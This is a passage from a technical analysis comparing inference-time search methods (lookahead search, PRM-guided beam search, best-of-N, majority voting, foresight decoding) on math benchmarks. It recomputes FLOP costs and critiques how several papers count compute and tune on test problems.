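This slightly overstates the cost, because rollouts stop at the end of the solution. In the worked example's 12-step solutions, candidates for the first nine steps have three-step rollouts. Candidates for the tenth step have two-step rollouts, those for the eleventh have one step, and those for the twelfth have none. That adds up to 30 rollout steps and 12 candidate steps, or 42 instead of 48. In general, for a solution of S steps and k smaller than S, the number is

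(k + 1)(S − k/2).

With 16 candidates, the generator writes 16 × 42 = 672 steps, compared with 192 in beam search. Including the prompt, it processes 33,700 tokens and uses 471.8 TFLOPs.

The PRM still produces 192 scores, but it has more text to read. Under the one-token rule, scoring takes 2.7 TFLOPs, as before. If the PRM reads every token once, including the rollouts, it processes 35,200 tokens and uses 492.8 TFLOPs. If it rereads the whole text for every score, it processes 105,600 tokens and uses 1,478.4 TFLOPs. The table gives the totals for the generator and verifier in TFLOPs:

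| k | Steps written | One token per score | Every token once | Whole prefix at every score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (beam search) | 192 | 138.5 | 292.6 | 1,278.2 |
| 1 | 368 | 261.7 | 539.0 | 1,524.6 |
| 3 | 672 | 474.5 | 964.6 | 1,950.2 |
| 11 (to the end) | 1,248 | 877.7 | 1,771.0 | 2,756.6 |

With k = 3, lookahead search uses 3.4, 3.3 or 1.5 times as much compute as beam search, depending on the rule for counting compute. The last ratio is low because the PRM rereads a long prefix for every score, so beam search already uses a lot of compute and the rollouts add only 29% to what the PRM reads.

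A program could avoid some of this work by keeping the first rollout step of each surviving candidate as one of that candidate's four continuations. Decoding at temperature 0 always gives the same text from the same starting point, so most of that continuation's rollout would already exist. The generator would then write 13 new steps for each kept prefix instead of 16. Snell and colleagues do not describe reusing rollouts this way.

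### The case for looking ahead

Lookahead search is worthwhile if later scores are more accurate, if a rollout at temperature 0 is typical of what the generator samples, and if the better scores help more than using the same compute for extra candidates.

Later scores are plausibly more accurate, because a step's score is a prediction of how the rest of the solution will go, and less remains to predict near the end. Gambit, the search method by Yang and colleagues, delays branching for this reason.

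Snell and colleagues argue that, given an accurate PRM, a larger k should improve the estimates. However, the more accurate the PRM already is, the less there is to improve. For a search that commits to one prefix z and completes it once, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* gives the ideal score as

Q(z) = E[U(Y)],

where Y is a completed solution sampled from that prefix. If U(Y) is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, Q(z) is the chance of success from z, which is also what a PRM with soft labels estimates. If the estimate is perfect, the average score after a few more sampled steps equals the current score. A single rollout then replaces a known average with one random draw from it.

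Suppose one candidate leads to the right answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. A perfect PRM always prefers the first. If the search instead samples one full rollout from each, checks both answers perfectly and breaks ties at random, it prefers the first only 60% of the time. Lookahead therefore helps only if the PRM's errors on early steps are larger than the error from relying on one rollout. If the PRM was trained on rollouts, its score already predicts what they would find, so much of the work of lookahead was done during training.

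Snell and colleagues use temperature 0 to minimise the variance between rollouts, but this can introduce a bias, because always taking the most likely token need not lead to the most common answer. *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) compared complete solutions from four generators on MATH-500. A majority vote over eight samples was 2.4 to 4.0 points more accurate than a single solution at temperature 0, so the two methods gave different answers on at least that share of problems. The bias is probably smaller in lookahead search, where a rollout is only three steps long. Averaging several sampled rollouts would reduce both the variance and the bias, but with four rollouts per candidate the generator would write 2,112 steps in the worked example, 11 times as many as in beam search.

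The better scores from lookahead search also have to outweigh the extra candidates that beam search could generate with the same compute. If every token counts once, lookahead search with 16 candidates and k = 3 uses about as much compute as beam search with 52 candidates. If both searches keep four prefixes at each step, beam search chooses them from 52 candidates and lookahead search from 16.

If the candidates' scores and their true chances of success are jointly normal with correlation r, the best-scoring four of 16 would have true chances averaging 1.20r standard deviations above the mean, and the best-scoring four of 52 would average 1.82r. Lookahead would have to make r about 1.5 times as large to match beam search. This is impossible if r is above about 0.66 for beam search, because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

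This model is rough, since real candidates include siblings that resemble each other and the scores are not normally distributed, but it shows how much the comparison depends on the counting rule. With a PRM that rereads everything, beam search could use only 24 candidates for the same compute, and lookahead would need to raise r by only about a fifth.

### Snell and colleagues' comparison

Snell and colleagues ran their experiment in 2024 on the 500 problems of MATH-500. The generator was PaLM 2-S*, a Google model prompted with four worked solutions, and the PRM was a fine-tuned version of the same model. Every method chose its final answer by a weighted vote. They gave each method up to 256 generations per problem and tested these settings:

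| Method | Branching factor M | Lookahead depth k |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-N | – | – |
| Beam search | √N and 4 | 0 |
| Lookahead search | √N and 4 | 3 |
| Lookahead search | √N | 1 |

Beam search clearly beat best-of-N at small budgets. Its lead shrank as the budget grew, and at large budgets it was often less accurate than best-of-N. Lookahead search generally had lower accuracy than the other methods at the same budget.

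Lookahead search has few candidates because its rollouts count toward the generation budget. With k = 3, a budget of 256 generations allows 64 candidates. A budget of 16 allows four, so with M = 4 the search keeps only one prefix at each step. A budget of four allows only one candidate, so the search cannot select between candidates.

Snell and colleagues attribute the poor results to the compute used by the rollouts and to stronger search exploiting the PRM's mistakes more. They support the second explanation with examples in which search produced repetitive filler steps or solutions only one or two steps long. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* cites work from 2021 in which searching deeper with learned value estimates also led to worse decisions in reinforcement learning.

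The two explanations imply different results when lookahead search and beam search have the same number of candidates. Lookahead search should do better if cost is its only problem, and worse if exploitation is the main problem. Snell and colleagues discuss only equal budgets, so their conclusion does not show whether the rollouts improve the scores at all.

Correcting the cost formula would probably not make lookahead search competitive. For a typical MATH solution of eight steps, the generator produces 26 steps per candidate, not the 32 that the formula counts. A nominal budget of 256 generations is therefore actually about 208, a difference of less than a third of a doubling.

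They also left out the PRM's compute. Because the PRM is as large as the generator, reading every token once would roughly double the total for every method and barely change their relative compute. A PRM that rereads everything would change it more. At the lengths in the worked example, 64 candidates with k = 3 would then use as much compute as beam search with 98 candidates, not 256, so the ranking at equal FLOPs could be different.

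The ranking of beam search and best-of-N may also depend on the models. *OpenR* (2024), an open-source framework for training and searching with reasoning models, found the reverse pattern on MATH. Best-of-N was better at budgets below 16, but beam search caught up at larger budgets and could do better above 32 when the PRM's last score decided the answer. That experiment used a different generator and PRM and did not include lookahead search.

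### Choosing a method by difficulty

The results differed greatly between easy and hard problems, which the averages don't show. Snell and colleagues compared beam search (with M = 4) and best-of-N at each of five difficulty levels, using budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256 generations. On levels 1 and 2, the easiest, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew, while best-of-N did not. On levels 3 and 4, beam search was consistently better. On level 5, no method made much progress.

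They suggest that the PRM judges most solutions to easy problems correctly, so stronger selection mainly amplifies its remaining errors. On harder problems, the generator is much less likely to write a correct solution without help, so guiding it during the solution is more useful. Neither method helps much when the generator almost never takes a correct path.

They therefore chose a method separately for each difficulty level. To avoid choosing and testing on the same problems, they split each level's 100 problems in half, picked the best setting on one half, measured it on the other, and then swapped the halves. With 16 generations per problem, this strategy came close to the accuracy of best-of-N with 64. The paper's claim of "up to 4×" less compute comes from this comparison.

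That figure is the saving at the most favourable point, not the typical saving. The abstract reports an improvement of more than 4× over best-of-N, but in the detailed results for search, the strategy can only "nearly outperform" best-of-N with a quarter of the generations. The paper's closing discussion gives a range of 2 to 4×. That discussion also covers a second approach, in which the model revises its own answers. With this approach, the strategy did outperform best-of-N with a quarter of the samples.

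The comparison doesn't count the compute used to estimate each problem's difficulty. Sorting the problems by pass@1 took 2,048 samples per problem and the answer key. Snell and colleagues also tried sorting them by the PRM's average score for the final answers, which a real system could calculate. The two sorting methods gave similar results at small budgets, but at large budgets only the one that used the answer key kept most of its advantage.

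Reducing a budget from 64 generations to 16 saves 48 generations, but estimating difficulty takes 2,048. With the model sizes and solution lengths of the worked example, sampling and scoring 2,048 solutions would take about 37,300 TFLOPs, roughly 43 times the 874 TFLOPs saved.

Snell and colleagues acknowledge that this would be a problem in practice. They point out that the samples used to estimate difficulty could also serve as candidate answers. That would help if a few samples were enough to estimate difficulty, but a search with a budget of 16 generations cannot reuse 2,048 samples. They suggest training a model to predict difficulty directly from the question, or switching between estimating difficulty and solving the problem. To save compute overall, the estimate would have to use less compute than 48 generations, not counting any samples the search can reuse.

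Counting the omitted verifier compute can also remove the saving. Beam search with 16 candidates uses a quarter as much compute as best-of-64 if the PRM processes each token once. But if the PRM reprocesses the prefix at every step, beam search uses 1,278 TFLOPs in the worked example and best-of-64 uses 1,166, so the fourfold saving becomes a 10% increase on any problem where the strategy uses beam search. The comparison with a model about 14 times larger calls for the same caution because it also relies on choosing the method by difficulty.

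### Foresight methods without a PRM

Most later work on lookahead has used foresight sampling, which replaces the PRM with the generator's own token probabilities. It has produced some gains on MATH-500 and AIME, but the published tests do not overturn the 2024 result because they do not compare lookahead with ordinary beam search using the same PRM and equal compute.

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Decoding*, keep four prefixes on MATH-500 and sample four next steps from each. Their method first drops candidates whose probability is unusually low, more than one standard deviation below the mean. The generator then writes a continuation of each remaining candidate. The method scores a candidate in two ways:

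- The advantage is the average log-probability of its continuation, minus the same figure for the previous step.
- The alignment is the share of all continuations that fall into the same cluster of similar texts.

The method combines the two scores and draws four candidates at random, favouring those with high combined scores. It uses the alignment score because a model can be very confident in a wrong step. After a minimum number of steps, if at least 70% of the continuations fall into one cluster, the search stops looking ahead and finishes the solutions normally.

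*Martingale Foresight Sampling* (MFS; Li, He and colleagues, 2026) drops the clustering and uses only the change in the continuation's probability. A martingale is a random process whose expected next value equals its current value. MFS instead looks for solutions whose score is expected to rise, and stops looking ahead when the best candidate no longer offers an improvement. It then completes the surviving solutions and takes a majority vote.

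The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 in per cent. The compute figures are relative to generating a single solution and are averaged over six reasoning benchmarks. Guided Decoding is a beam search in which the generator evaluates its own steps, and Predictive Decoding is an earlier foresight method.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Compute | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
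| Single solution | 31.0 | 1× | 12.2 | 1× |
| Guided Decoding | 31.2 | 49× | 10.8 | 87× |
| MCTS | 34.4 | 134× | 10.8 | 115× |
| Predictive Decoding | 34.0 | 51× | 11.0 | 58× |
| φ-Decoding without foresight | 35.0 | 9× | 11.4 | 15× |
| φ-Decoding | 38.2 | 48× | 16.4 | 44× |
| MFS | 38.2 | 33× | 17.6 | 35× |

Foresight improved φ-Decoding by 3.2 points with Llama and 5.0 with Mistral. This supports the idea that rollouts can improve the choice of steps, at least when the original score is weak. Rollouts have more to add to a token probability than to a PRM score, because a token probability indicates how confident the generator is in a step, while a PRM is trained to predict whether the solution will succeed.

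The improvement took five times the compute with Llama and three times with Mistral. When Xu and colleagues removed foresight, they did not add candidates to keep the compute equal, so the results do not show that rollouts were the best use of it. With Llama, the version without foresight scored 4.0 points higher than a single solution and beat both MCTS and Predictive Decoding using a fraction of their compute.

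MFS matched φ-Decoding on MATH-500 with Llama and used about a third less compute on average. Li and colleagues probably reused the baseline results of Xu and colleagues, since the numbers are identical to the last digit. MFS's final vote may also explain part of its performance, since φ-Decoding returns only one of its completed solutions.

Both papers count 6 operations per parameter per output token, which is the figure for training. Their totals are therefore three times too high for generation, although the ratios are unaffected. The listed total for MFS with Llama on MATH-500 is 1.02 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. If that covers all 500 problems, as its size suggests, the corrected figure is about 680 TFLOPs per problem, equivalent to generating about 42,600 tokens. The same compute would generate about 70 independent solutions of 600 tokens, but neither paper compares its method with majority voting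 or best-of-N.

Keeping four prefixes instead of eight lowered MFS's accuracy from 38.2% to 35.0% and cut its compute by nearly three quarters. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the compute needed for foresight "remains a constraint".

The low baseline is another reason for caution. Bilal and colleagues measured 46.4% on MATH-500 for a Llama-3.1-8B model with one solution at temperature 0, well above the 38.2% that both foresight methods reached. Differences in the model version, prompt or grading could explain the gap. MFS takes its final vote partly because the model sometimes gives no explicit answer, so some of the gain over a single solution may come from recovering missing answers rather than from better reasoning.

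On AIME 2024, Xu and colleagues report these accuracies, in per cent:

| Generator | Single solution | Predictive Decoding | φ-Decoding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 9.17 | 13.33 | 16.67 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 37.81 | 20.00 | 46.67 |

The gains from φ-Decoding amount to two or three problems out of 30. The single-solution figures must be averages over several runs, because they don't correspond to whole numbers of problems, while the search results could each come from one run. The reasoning model R1-Distill-Llama-8B solved about five fewer problems with Predictive Decoding, so looking ahead can lower accuracy considerably when the score at the end of the rollout is misleading. Xu and colleagues list no FLOPs with these results.

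Bilal and colleagues included a simpler lookahead method as a baseline for their own technique, in which a model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its solutions. The lookahead method samples eight continuations at each of three checkpoints and follows the one in which the generator is most confident. Its accuracy on MATH-500, in per cent, was close to that of a majority vote over eight solutions:

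| Generator | Majority voting | Best-of-8 | Lookahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.0 | 81.0 | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 29.4 | 29.6 | 28.8 |
| Ministral-8B | 59.2 | 61.4 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 48.8 |

Lookahead scored below best-of-8 for every generator. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, it tied with best-of-8 in four of the eight comparisons and solved one or two fewer problems in the other four. Best-of-8 had the advantage of a 32-billion-parameter verifier, but it also used far more compute for scoring. Majority voting is a fairer comparison because it has no verifier either, and lookahead was within about a point of it on MATH-500. The beam search in the same experiment works on single tokens, so comparing lookahead with it doesn't test whether lookahead improves a search over steps.

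ThinkBooster, the framework by Smirnov and colleagues, could provide a more direct test. It includes φ-Decoding, best-of-N, majority voting and PRM-guided beam search, and counts FLOPs the same way for all four. The published experiments cover the other three methods on MATH-500 and AIME but give no results for φ-Decoding.

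## Accuracy gained per counted FLOP on MATH-500 and AIME

Smirnov and colleagues ran majority voting, best-of-N and beam search in the same software and counted FLOPs the same way for all of them. PRM-guided beam search used 17 times as much compute as best-of-N on MATH-500 and was no more accurate. On AIME 2024 it used 50 times as much and was less accurate than generating a single solution. Much of the difference in compute comes from unequal numbers of candidates and from how the software counts FLOPs. These factors don't explain the poor accuracy on AIME, but other experiments with models that reason at length suggest an explanation.

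### The ThinkBooster results

The generator was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, a set of 675 olympiad-level problems, and the reasoning model Qwen3-8B on AIME. The PRM was always Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Voting and best-of-N used eight samples. Beam search kept five prefixes with eight continuations each for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and three prefixes with five continuations each for Qwen3-8B.

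Accuracies are percentages averaged over three runs, with standard deviations. TFLOPs are totals for the whole benchmark. The last column is the accuracy gain over a single solution divided by the compute multiple.

| Benchmark | Method | Accuracy | TFLOPs | Multiple of one solution | Points gained per multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | One solution | 83.2 ± 0.0 | 5,133 | 1 | – |
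| | Majority voting | 86.4 ± 0.5 | 35,680 | 7.0 | 0.46 |
| | Best-of-8, PRM | 87.4 ± 0.3 | 80,320 | 15.6 | 0.27 |
| | Beam search, PRM | 87.2 ± 0.6 | 1,394,301 | 272 | 0.015 |
| OlympiadBench | One solution | 39.3 ± 0.0 | 9,684 | 1 | – |
| | Majority voting | 44.7 ± 0.6 | 69,723 | 7.2 | 0.75 |
| | Best-of-8, PRM | 45.9 ± 1.0 | 165,576 | 17.1 | 0.39 |
| | Beam search, PRM | 47.6 ± 1.0 | 3,957,131 | 409 | 0.020 |
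| AIME 2024 | One solution | 75.6 ± 2.7 | 6,627 | 1 | – |
| | Majority voting | 82.2 ± 1.9 | 52,797 | 8.0 | 0.83 |
| | Best-of-8, PRM | 81.1 ± 3.8 | 65,399 | 9.9 | 0.56 |
| | Beam search, PRM | 71.1 ± 1.9 | 3,294,504 | 497 | −0.009 |
| AIME 2025 | One solution | 64.4 ± 6.2 | 8,084 | 1 | – |
| | Majority voting | 73.3 ± 5.8 | 53,685 | 6.6 | 1.34 |
| | Best-of-8, PRM | 74.4 ± 3.9 | 76,286 | 9.4 | 1.06 |
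| | Beam search, PRM | 66.7 ± 9.4 | 3,625,247 | 448 | 0.005 |

Majority voting gained the most accuracy per unit of compute on all four benchmarks. However, this ratio tends to be higher at small budgets, because the first few samples bring most of the gain. A fairer comparison would give voting the same 80,320 TFLOPs that best-of-8 used on MATH-500, enough for 18 samples. Smirnov and colleagues did not run that test, but Fadeeva and colleagues found that voting with a smaller Qwen model on MATH rose from 75.2% accuracy with five samples to 76.5% with 25, or about 0.6 points per doubling. At that rate, voting over 18 samples would reach about 87.0% on MATH-500, and best-of-8 would lead by two problems out of 500.

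Best-of-8 also appears to use less compute on AIME than it would if the PRM read whole solutions. Smirnov and colleagues scored eight solutions per problem with a PRM and, separately, with token probabilities. Token probabilities add no compute, so the difference between the two totals is the PRM's compute, which was 12,944 TFLOPs on AIME 2024 and 12,936 on AIME 2025. That corresponds to about 3,850 tokens per solution in both years, although the solutions averaged roughly 13,700 tokens in 2024 and 16,500 in 2025. The PRM therefore seems to have had an input limit and to have read only about a quarter of each solution. If it had read everything, best-of-8 on AIME 2024 would have used about 15 times as much compute as one solution, and the gain per multiple would have fallen from 0.56 to 0.37.

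Token probabilities were a poor substitute for the PRM. On MATH-500, best-of-8 with four scores based on token probabilities reached 84.5% to 86.0%, below the 86.4% that voting reached with almost the same compute. On AIME 2024, best-of-8 with any of the four scores was no more accurate than generating a single solution.

Extended thinking, which makes the model continue one solution past the point where it would have stopped, did better. It reached 78.9% on AIME 2024 with four times the compute of a normal solution, the same accuracy gain per multiple of compute as voting. MUR, a method that branches only at steps where the generator is uncertain, reached 77.8% on AIME 2024 with the PRM, but used 218 times the compute of one solution.

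### Noise and tuning

With three runs, the standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by √3. On MATH-500, best-of-8 and beam search differ by 0.2 points, or one problem, with a standard error of about 0.4, so they are indistinguishable. Beam search leads best-of-8 by 1.7 points on OlympiadBench, about two standard errors, and by 1.2 points on Gaokao 2023 EN, a set of 385 exam problems, so its advantage on those two benchmarks is probably real. Smirnov and colleagues conclude that beam search with a PRM has the highest absolute performance on mathematics, which is true of these two benchmarks but not of MATH-500 or AIME.

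On AIME 2024, voting beat beam search by 11.1 points, or only a little more than three problems. The gap is about seven standard errors, too large for sampling noise to explain. On AIME 2025, beam search scored 2.3 points higher than a single solution, but its runs varied too much for this to be evidence of an improvement.

The single-solution results on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench have a standard deviation of zero in both accuracy and compute. Three independent runs at the stated temperature of 0.7 would not agree that closely. The results probably come from one run, or from runs at temperature 0, so the noise in the baseline is unknown.

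Smirnov and colleagues may also have tuned the scored methods on the test problems. Each scored method needs a rule for combining step scores and a window of steps to combine. They chose the best rule and window by grid search, separately for each method and scorer, and name no separate set of problems for this. The choice also varies by benchmark. Best-of-8 multiplies the PRM scores of all steps on MATH-500 but takes the lowest score, with a window of 15 steps, on AIME. Tuning these settings on the test problems would favour the scored methods over majority voting, which has no such settings.

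The method of combining step scores could affect accuracy by as much as the differences in the table. When Fadeeva and colleagues weighted votes by PRM scores on MATH, accuracy was 80.5% with the product of the step scores, 80.1% with the lowest score and 77.5% with the average. Best-of-8's one-point lead over voting on MATH-500 is therefore weak evidence that the PRM improves accuracy.

### Where beam search's FLOPs went

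Most of the compute in PRM-guided beam search went into scoring. On MATH-500, beam search with token-probability scores used between 304,000 and 380,000 TFLOPs. If the PRM-guided search generated about as much text, the PRM used the remaining 1.0 to 1.1 million TFLOPs, or 73% to 78% of the total.

The formula for a verifier that rereads the whole prefix supports this estimate. Scoring took roughly 2,150 TFLOPs per problem. For a 100-token prompt and a 600-token solution in nine steps, a realistic number of steps for MATH, the PRM reads 3,900 tokens per candidate, 900 from reading the prompt nine times and 3,000 from the growing solution. The formula then gives 2,184 TFLOPs for 40 candidates.

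On AIME 2024, the same subtraction gives a PRM share of 76% to 80% for three of the four token-probability scores. For the fourth, the probability of the whole sequence, the share is only 45%, because beam search with that score used 1.8 million TFLOPs without any PRM. A sequence becomes less probable with every token, so this score probably favours short steps, and shorter steps mean that FLOPs are counted over more rounds.

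The generator's total also appears to include repeated text. On AIME 2024, the least compute-intensive beam search without a PRM used 99 times as much compute as one solution, although it had only 15 candidates at a time. Longer solutions cannot explain this, because they would have to average about 91,000 tokens and the limit was 32,768. The software must be counting each kept prefix again when the generator extends it, though only once for all the continuations sampled from it.

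The gap between beam search and best-of-8 therefore has two parts:

| Benchmark | Beam search relative to best-of-8 | From more candidates | From recounting and longer text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 17.4× | 5× (40 against 8) | 3.5× |
| AIME 2024 | 50.4× | 1.9× (15 against 8) | 27× |

Recounting FLOPs matters far more on AIME than on MATH-500 because AIME solutions are longer and have many more steps. Chen and colleagues gave both methods the same number of candidates and counted one token per score. They found that the two methods' compute on MATH-500 was within 0.5% of each other.

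If every token were counted once, beam search on MATH-500 would take about 402,000 TFLOPs, which is five times as much as best-of-8 and 78 times the compute of one solution, rather than 272 times. The accuracy gained per multiple of one solution's compute would rise from 0.015 to 0.05. This is a fifth of the gain for best-of-8, because beam search used five times as many candidates without being more accurate. On OlympiadBench, the extra candidates may entirely explain why beam search came first. Smirnov and colleagues did not run best-of-40, which would have been the natural comparison.

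### A comparison with similar budgets

Fadeeva and colleagues used the ThinkBooster code to compare beam search with voting over 25 full solutions. Their beam search kept five prefixes and sampled five continuations of each, giving 25 candidates per step. They counted each token once when calculating the verifier's compute. The generator was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, with two 7-billion-parameter process reward models (PRMs). One PRM estimates whether a step is correct, and the other, trained on the results of ten continuations per prefix, estimates whether the prefix will lead to a correct answer.

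The accuracies below are for 500 MATH problems and average five runs. The token and FLOP columns are averages per MATH problem.

| Method | MATH accuracy, % | Tokens generated | TFLOPs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One solution | 70.6 | 587 | 2.1 |
| Majority voting, 5 samples | 75.2 | 2,928 | 9.1 |
| Majority voting, 25 samples | 76.5 | 14,778 | 44.6 |
| Weighted vote, 5 samples | 78.0 | 2,964 | 52.0 |
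| Weighted vote, 25 samples | 80.5 | 14,791 | 253.1 |
| Beam search, step correctness | 77.4 | 19,837 | 338.9 |
| Beam search, future outcome | 80.1 | 12,337 | 211.4 |
| Verifier-guided self-consistency | 81.2 | 13,839 | 264.8 |

Beam search no longer uses many times more compute than sampling. With the future-outcome PRM, it used 16% less compute than the weighted vote over 25 solutions and was 0.4 points less accurate, a difference of two problems. With the step-correctness PRM, which also supplied the weights for the vote, it used 34% more compute than the vote and was 3.1 points less accurate. A weighted vote over five solutions was more accurate than that search and used less than a sixth of the compute.

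The PRM was worth the extra compute here. The weighted vote over five solutions was 1.5 points more accurate than plain voting over 25 and used only 17% more compute, even though the PRM is almost five times the size of the generator.

Beam search's advantage almost disappeared on OlympiadBench, where it had done best in the ThinkBooster results. It reached 38.5% with the step-correctness PRM and 43.8% with the future-outcome PRM, against 43.6% for the weighted vote. This fits the explanation that beam search won in the earlier experiment because it had more candidates, but doesn't settle the question, because the generator here is smaller.

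Verifier-guided self-consistency, Fadeeva and colleagues' own method, considers candidate steps one at a time and accepts each with a probability that rises with its scores from both PRMs. After five rejections, it samples one of the rejected steps, favouring high scores. It generates five solutions this way and takes a majority vote. On MATH, it scored 0.7 points higher than the weighted vote with 5% more compute, and the three best methods at this budget were within about a point of each other.

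The choice of verifier can matter more than the choice of search. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* compares ways of training a PRM while keeping the beam search fixed, with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator. With 48 candidates per step and a 4-billion-parameter PRM, the search scored 4.9 points higher on MATH-500 when the PRM was trained with the paper's proposed method than when it was trained on final outcomes alone. The search used the same nominal compute in both cases.

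### Four kinds of beam search on reasoning models

The generators in the last two MATH experiments write short solutions with clear steps. Reasoning models such as Qwen3-8B write thousands of tokens in which they try approaches, check them and start again. ThinkBooster splits this text into steps by looking for phrases that signal a conclusion, a check or a correction, so its steps are less natural units than the lines of a worked solution.

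Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, also tested beam search on reasoning models, as did Wang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues. They use the same name for quite different procedures:

| Experiment | Text between selections | Source of the score | Candidates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smirnov and colleagues | One step | Separate 7B PRM, or token probabilities | 15 |
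| Agarwal and colleagues | Apparently one token | Generator's own probabilities | 8 |
| Wang and colleagues | A block of 4,096 tokens | Separate 1.5B value model | 64 to 256 |
| Yang and colleagues | About 200 tokens | Small network reading the generator's internal states | 256 |

### Beam search without a verifier

Agarwal and colleagues generated more than 30 billion tokens with eight open models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Their beam search keeps the most probable partial texts and has no verifier. They compared a beam of eight with a majority vote over eight samples. These are the results for five of the models, with accuracy in per cent and tokens averaged over all the benchmarks:

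| Model | AIME 2024, beam | AIME 2024, vote | AIME 2025, beam | AIME 2025, vote | Tokens, beam | Tokens, vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QwQ-32B | 76.7 | 83.3 | 60.0 | 80.0 | 107,000 | 106,000 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.3 | 90.0 | 73.3 | 80.0 | 98,900 | 89,600 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73.3 | 80.0 | 70.0 | 83.3 | 34,800 | 32,000 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 33.3 | 83.3 | 26.7 | 46.7 | 33,100 | 35,800 |
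| DeepSeek-Chat | 26.7 | 43.3 | 23.3 | 33.3 | 50,300 | 31,600 |

Agarwal and colleagues report the two AIME 2025 exams separately, which gives three AIME comparisons for each of the seven models with beam search results. Voting beat beam search in 19 of the 21 comparisons, tied in one and lost in one. Widening the beam left accuracy flat or lowered it. These results are strong evidence against choosing solutions by probability, but they don't apply to searches guided by a PRM.

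Their recommendations depend on the compute budget and never include beam search. With plenty of compute, they recommend a majority vote over as many samples as possible for every model. With little compute, they recommend a single greedy solution for models that benefit from long reasoning on hard problems, such as GPT-OSS-120B. For the others, such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, they recommend starting many solutions and keeping the first to finish.

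The advice to keep the first finished solution rests on a token count that appears to leave out the abandoned solutions. With this method, QwQ-32B reportedly generated 9,600 tokens in sequence and 10,400 in total, compared with 106,000 for voting. But if eight solutions run in parallel until one finishes after 9,600 tokens, the model generates about 77,000 tokens. Counting all of them would reduce the saving from 90% to about 27%, although the answer would still arrive sooner.

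### Blocks in place of steps

Wang and colleagues avoid the problem of defining steps by selecting among blocks of 4,096 tokens. Their value-guided search (VGS) samples two continuations of each kept prefix, keeps the better one, and ends with a weighted vote. At larger budgets it runs several independent searches, as in DVTS. The generators are versions of Qwen that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 model. Accuracies are in per cent:

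| Generator | Generations | Benchmark | One solution | Majority voting | VGS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B | 256 | AIME 2024 | 28.2 | 71.0 | 72.0 |
| 1.5B | 256 | AIME 2025 | 22.4 | 38.9 | 46.7 |
| 7B | 128 | AIME 2024 | 54.8 | 77.1 | 82.2 |
| 7B | 128 | AIME 2025 | 40.9 | 56.5 | 59.4 |
| 14B | 64 | AIME 2024 | 72.4 | 80.6 | 86.7 |
| 14B | 64 | AIME 2025 | 53.9 | 67.0 | 59.6 |

AIME 2025 is the cleaner test because Wang and colleagues used AIME 2024 to choose the version of the value model and to study the block size and the number of continuations. As the generator gets stronger, the gain over voting on AIME 2025 falls from 7.8 points to 2.9, then becomes a loss of 7.4 points. The value model was trained on continuations written by the 1.5-billion-parameter generator, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the 14-billion-parameter model's reasoning differs too much from those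 continuations.

Search contributed little of the gain. For the smallest generator, a weighted vote over 256 independent solutions, using the same value model, reached 69.6% on AIME 2024 and 45.1% on AIME 2025. Selecting blocks during generation raised those scores by 2.4 and 1.6 points, less than one problem each year. Over both years of AIME and two Harvard-MIT tournaments, it added 2.5 points, or three problems out of 120.

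The extra compute was also small. VGS solutions averaged 11,219 tokens, compared with 12,793 for ordinary sampling. If the value model reads every token once, VGS uses about 12% less compute than the weighted vote and roughly 1.75 times as much as majority voting. If the value model rereads the solution from the beginning at each block, VGS still uses only about 2.7 times as much as majority voting, because a typical solution has three scoring points. Because the blocks are large, the counting rule matters much less than it did for ThinkBooster.

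Larger blocks also improved accuracy. Wang and colleagues tried sizes from 16 to 16,384 tokens on AIME 2024, and 4,096 was the best at all three budgets they tested. When they used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the same PRM that Smirnov and colleagues used, the search reached 71.1% on AIME 2024 and 38.9% on AIME 2025, practically the same as majority voting.

These two findings suggest why beam search did so badly on AIME in the ThinkBooster results. It selected after every short step, using a PRM whose scores are of little use on long reasoning. The PRM's apparent input limit would make the scores worse, since the input could not include both the beginning of a long prefix and the newest step. The PRM's weaknesses cannot be the full explanation, because beam search with token-probability scores did not beat a single solution on AIME 2024 either.

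### Thought-level beam search

Gambit, a method by Yang and colleagues, applies mild selection late in generation. It matched or exceeded the accuracy of majority voting with far fewer tokens. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking on AIME 2025, estimating compute as 2 × P × T, where P is the number of parameters and T the number of tokens, gives about 48,200 TFLOPs per problem for majority voting and 24,600 for Gambit, whose scorer adds almost no compute.

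The counting rules make a large difference. With an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gambit used about 67,000 TFLOPs per AIME 2025 problem, with inherited text counted only once. Smirnov and colleagues list about 121,000 for a generator of the same size, although their search had 15 candidates and Gambit's had 256.

An example from Yang and colleagues shows how late branching can correct an answer with few new tokens. The task is to find the average number of regions formed when two perpendicular diameters and 25 random chords divide a disk. The correct answer is 204. One solution of about 34,000 tokens gave 203 because it did not count the undivided disk as the first region. A branch from that solution reused 31,404 tokens and added only 3,649. The added tokens included a check of the formula for the case with no random chords, which revealed the mistake and led to the correct answer.

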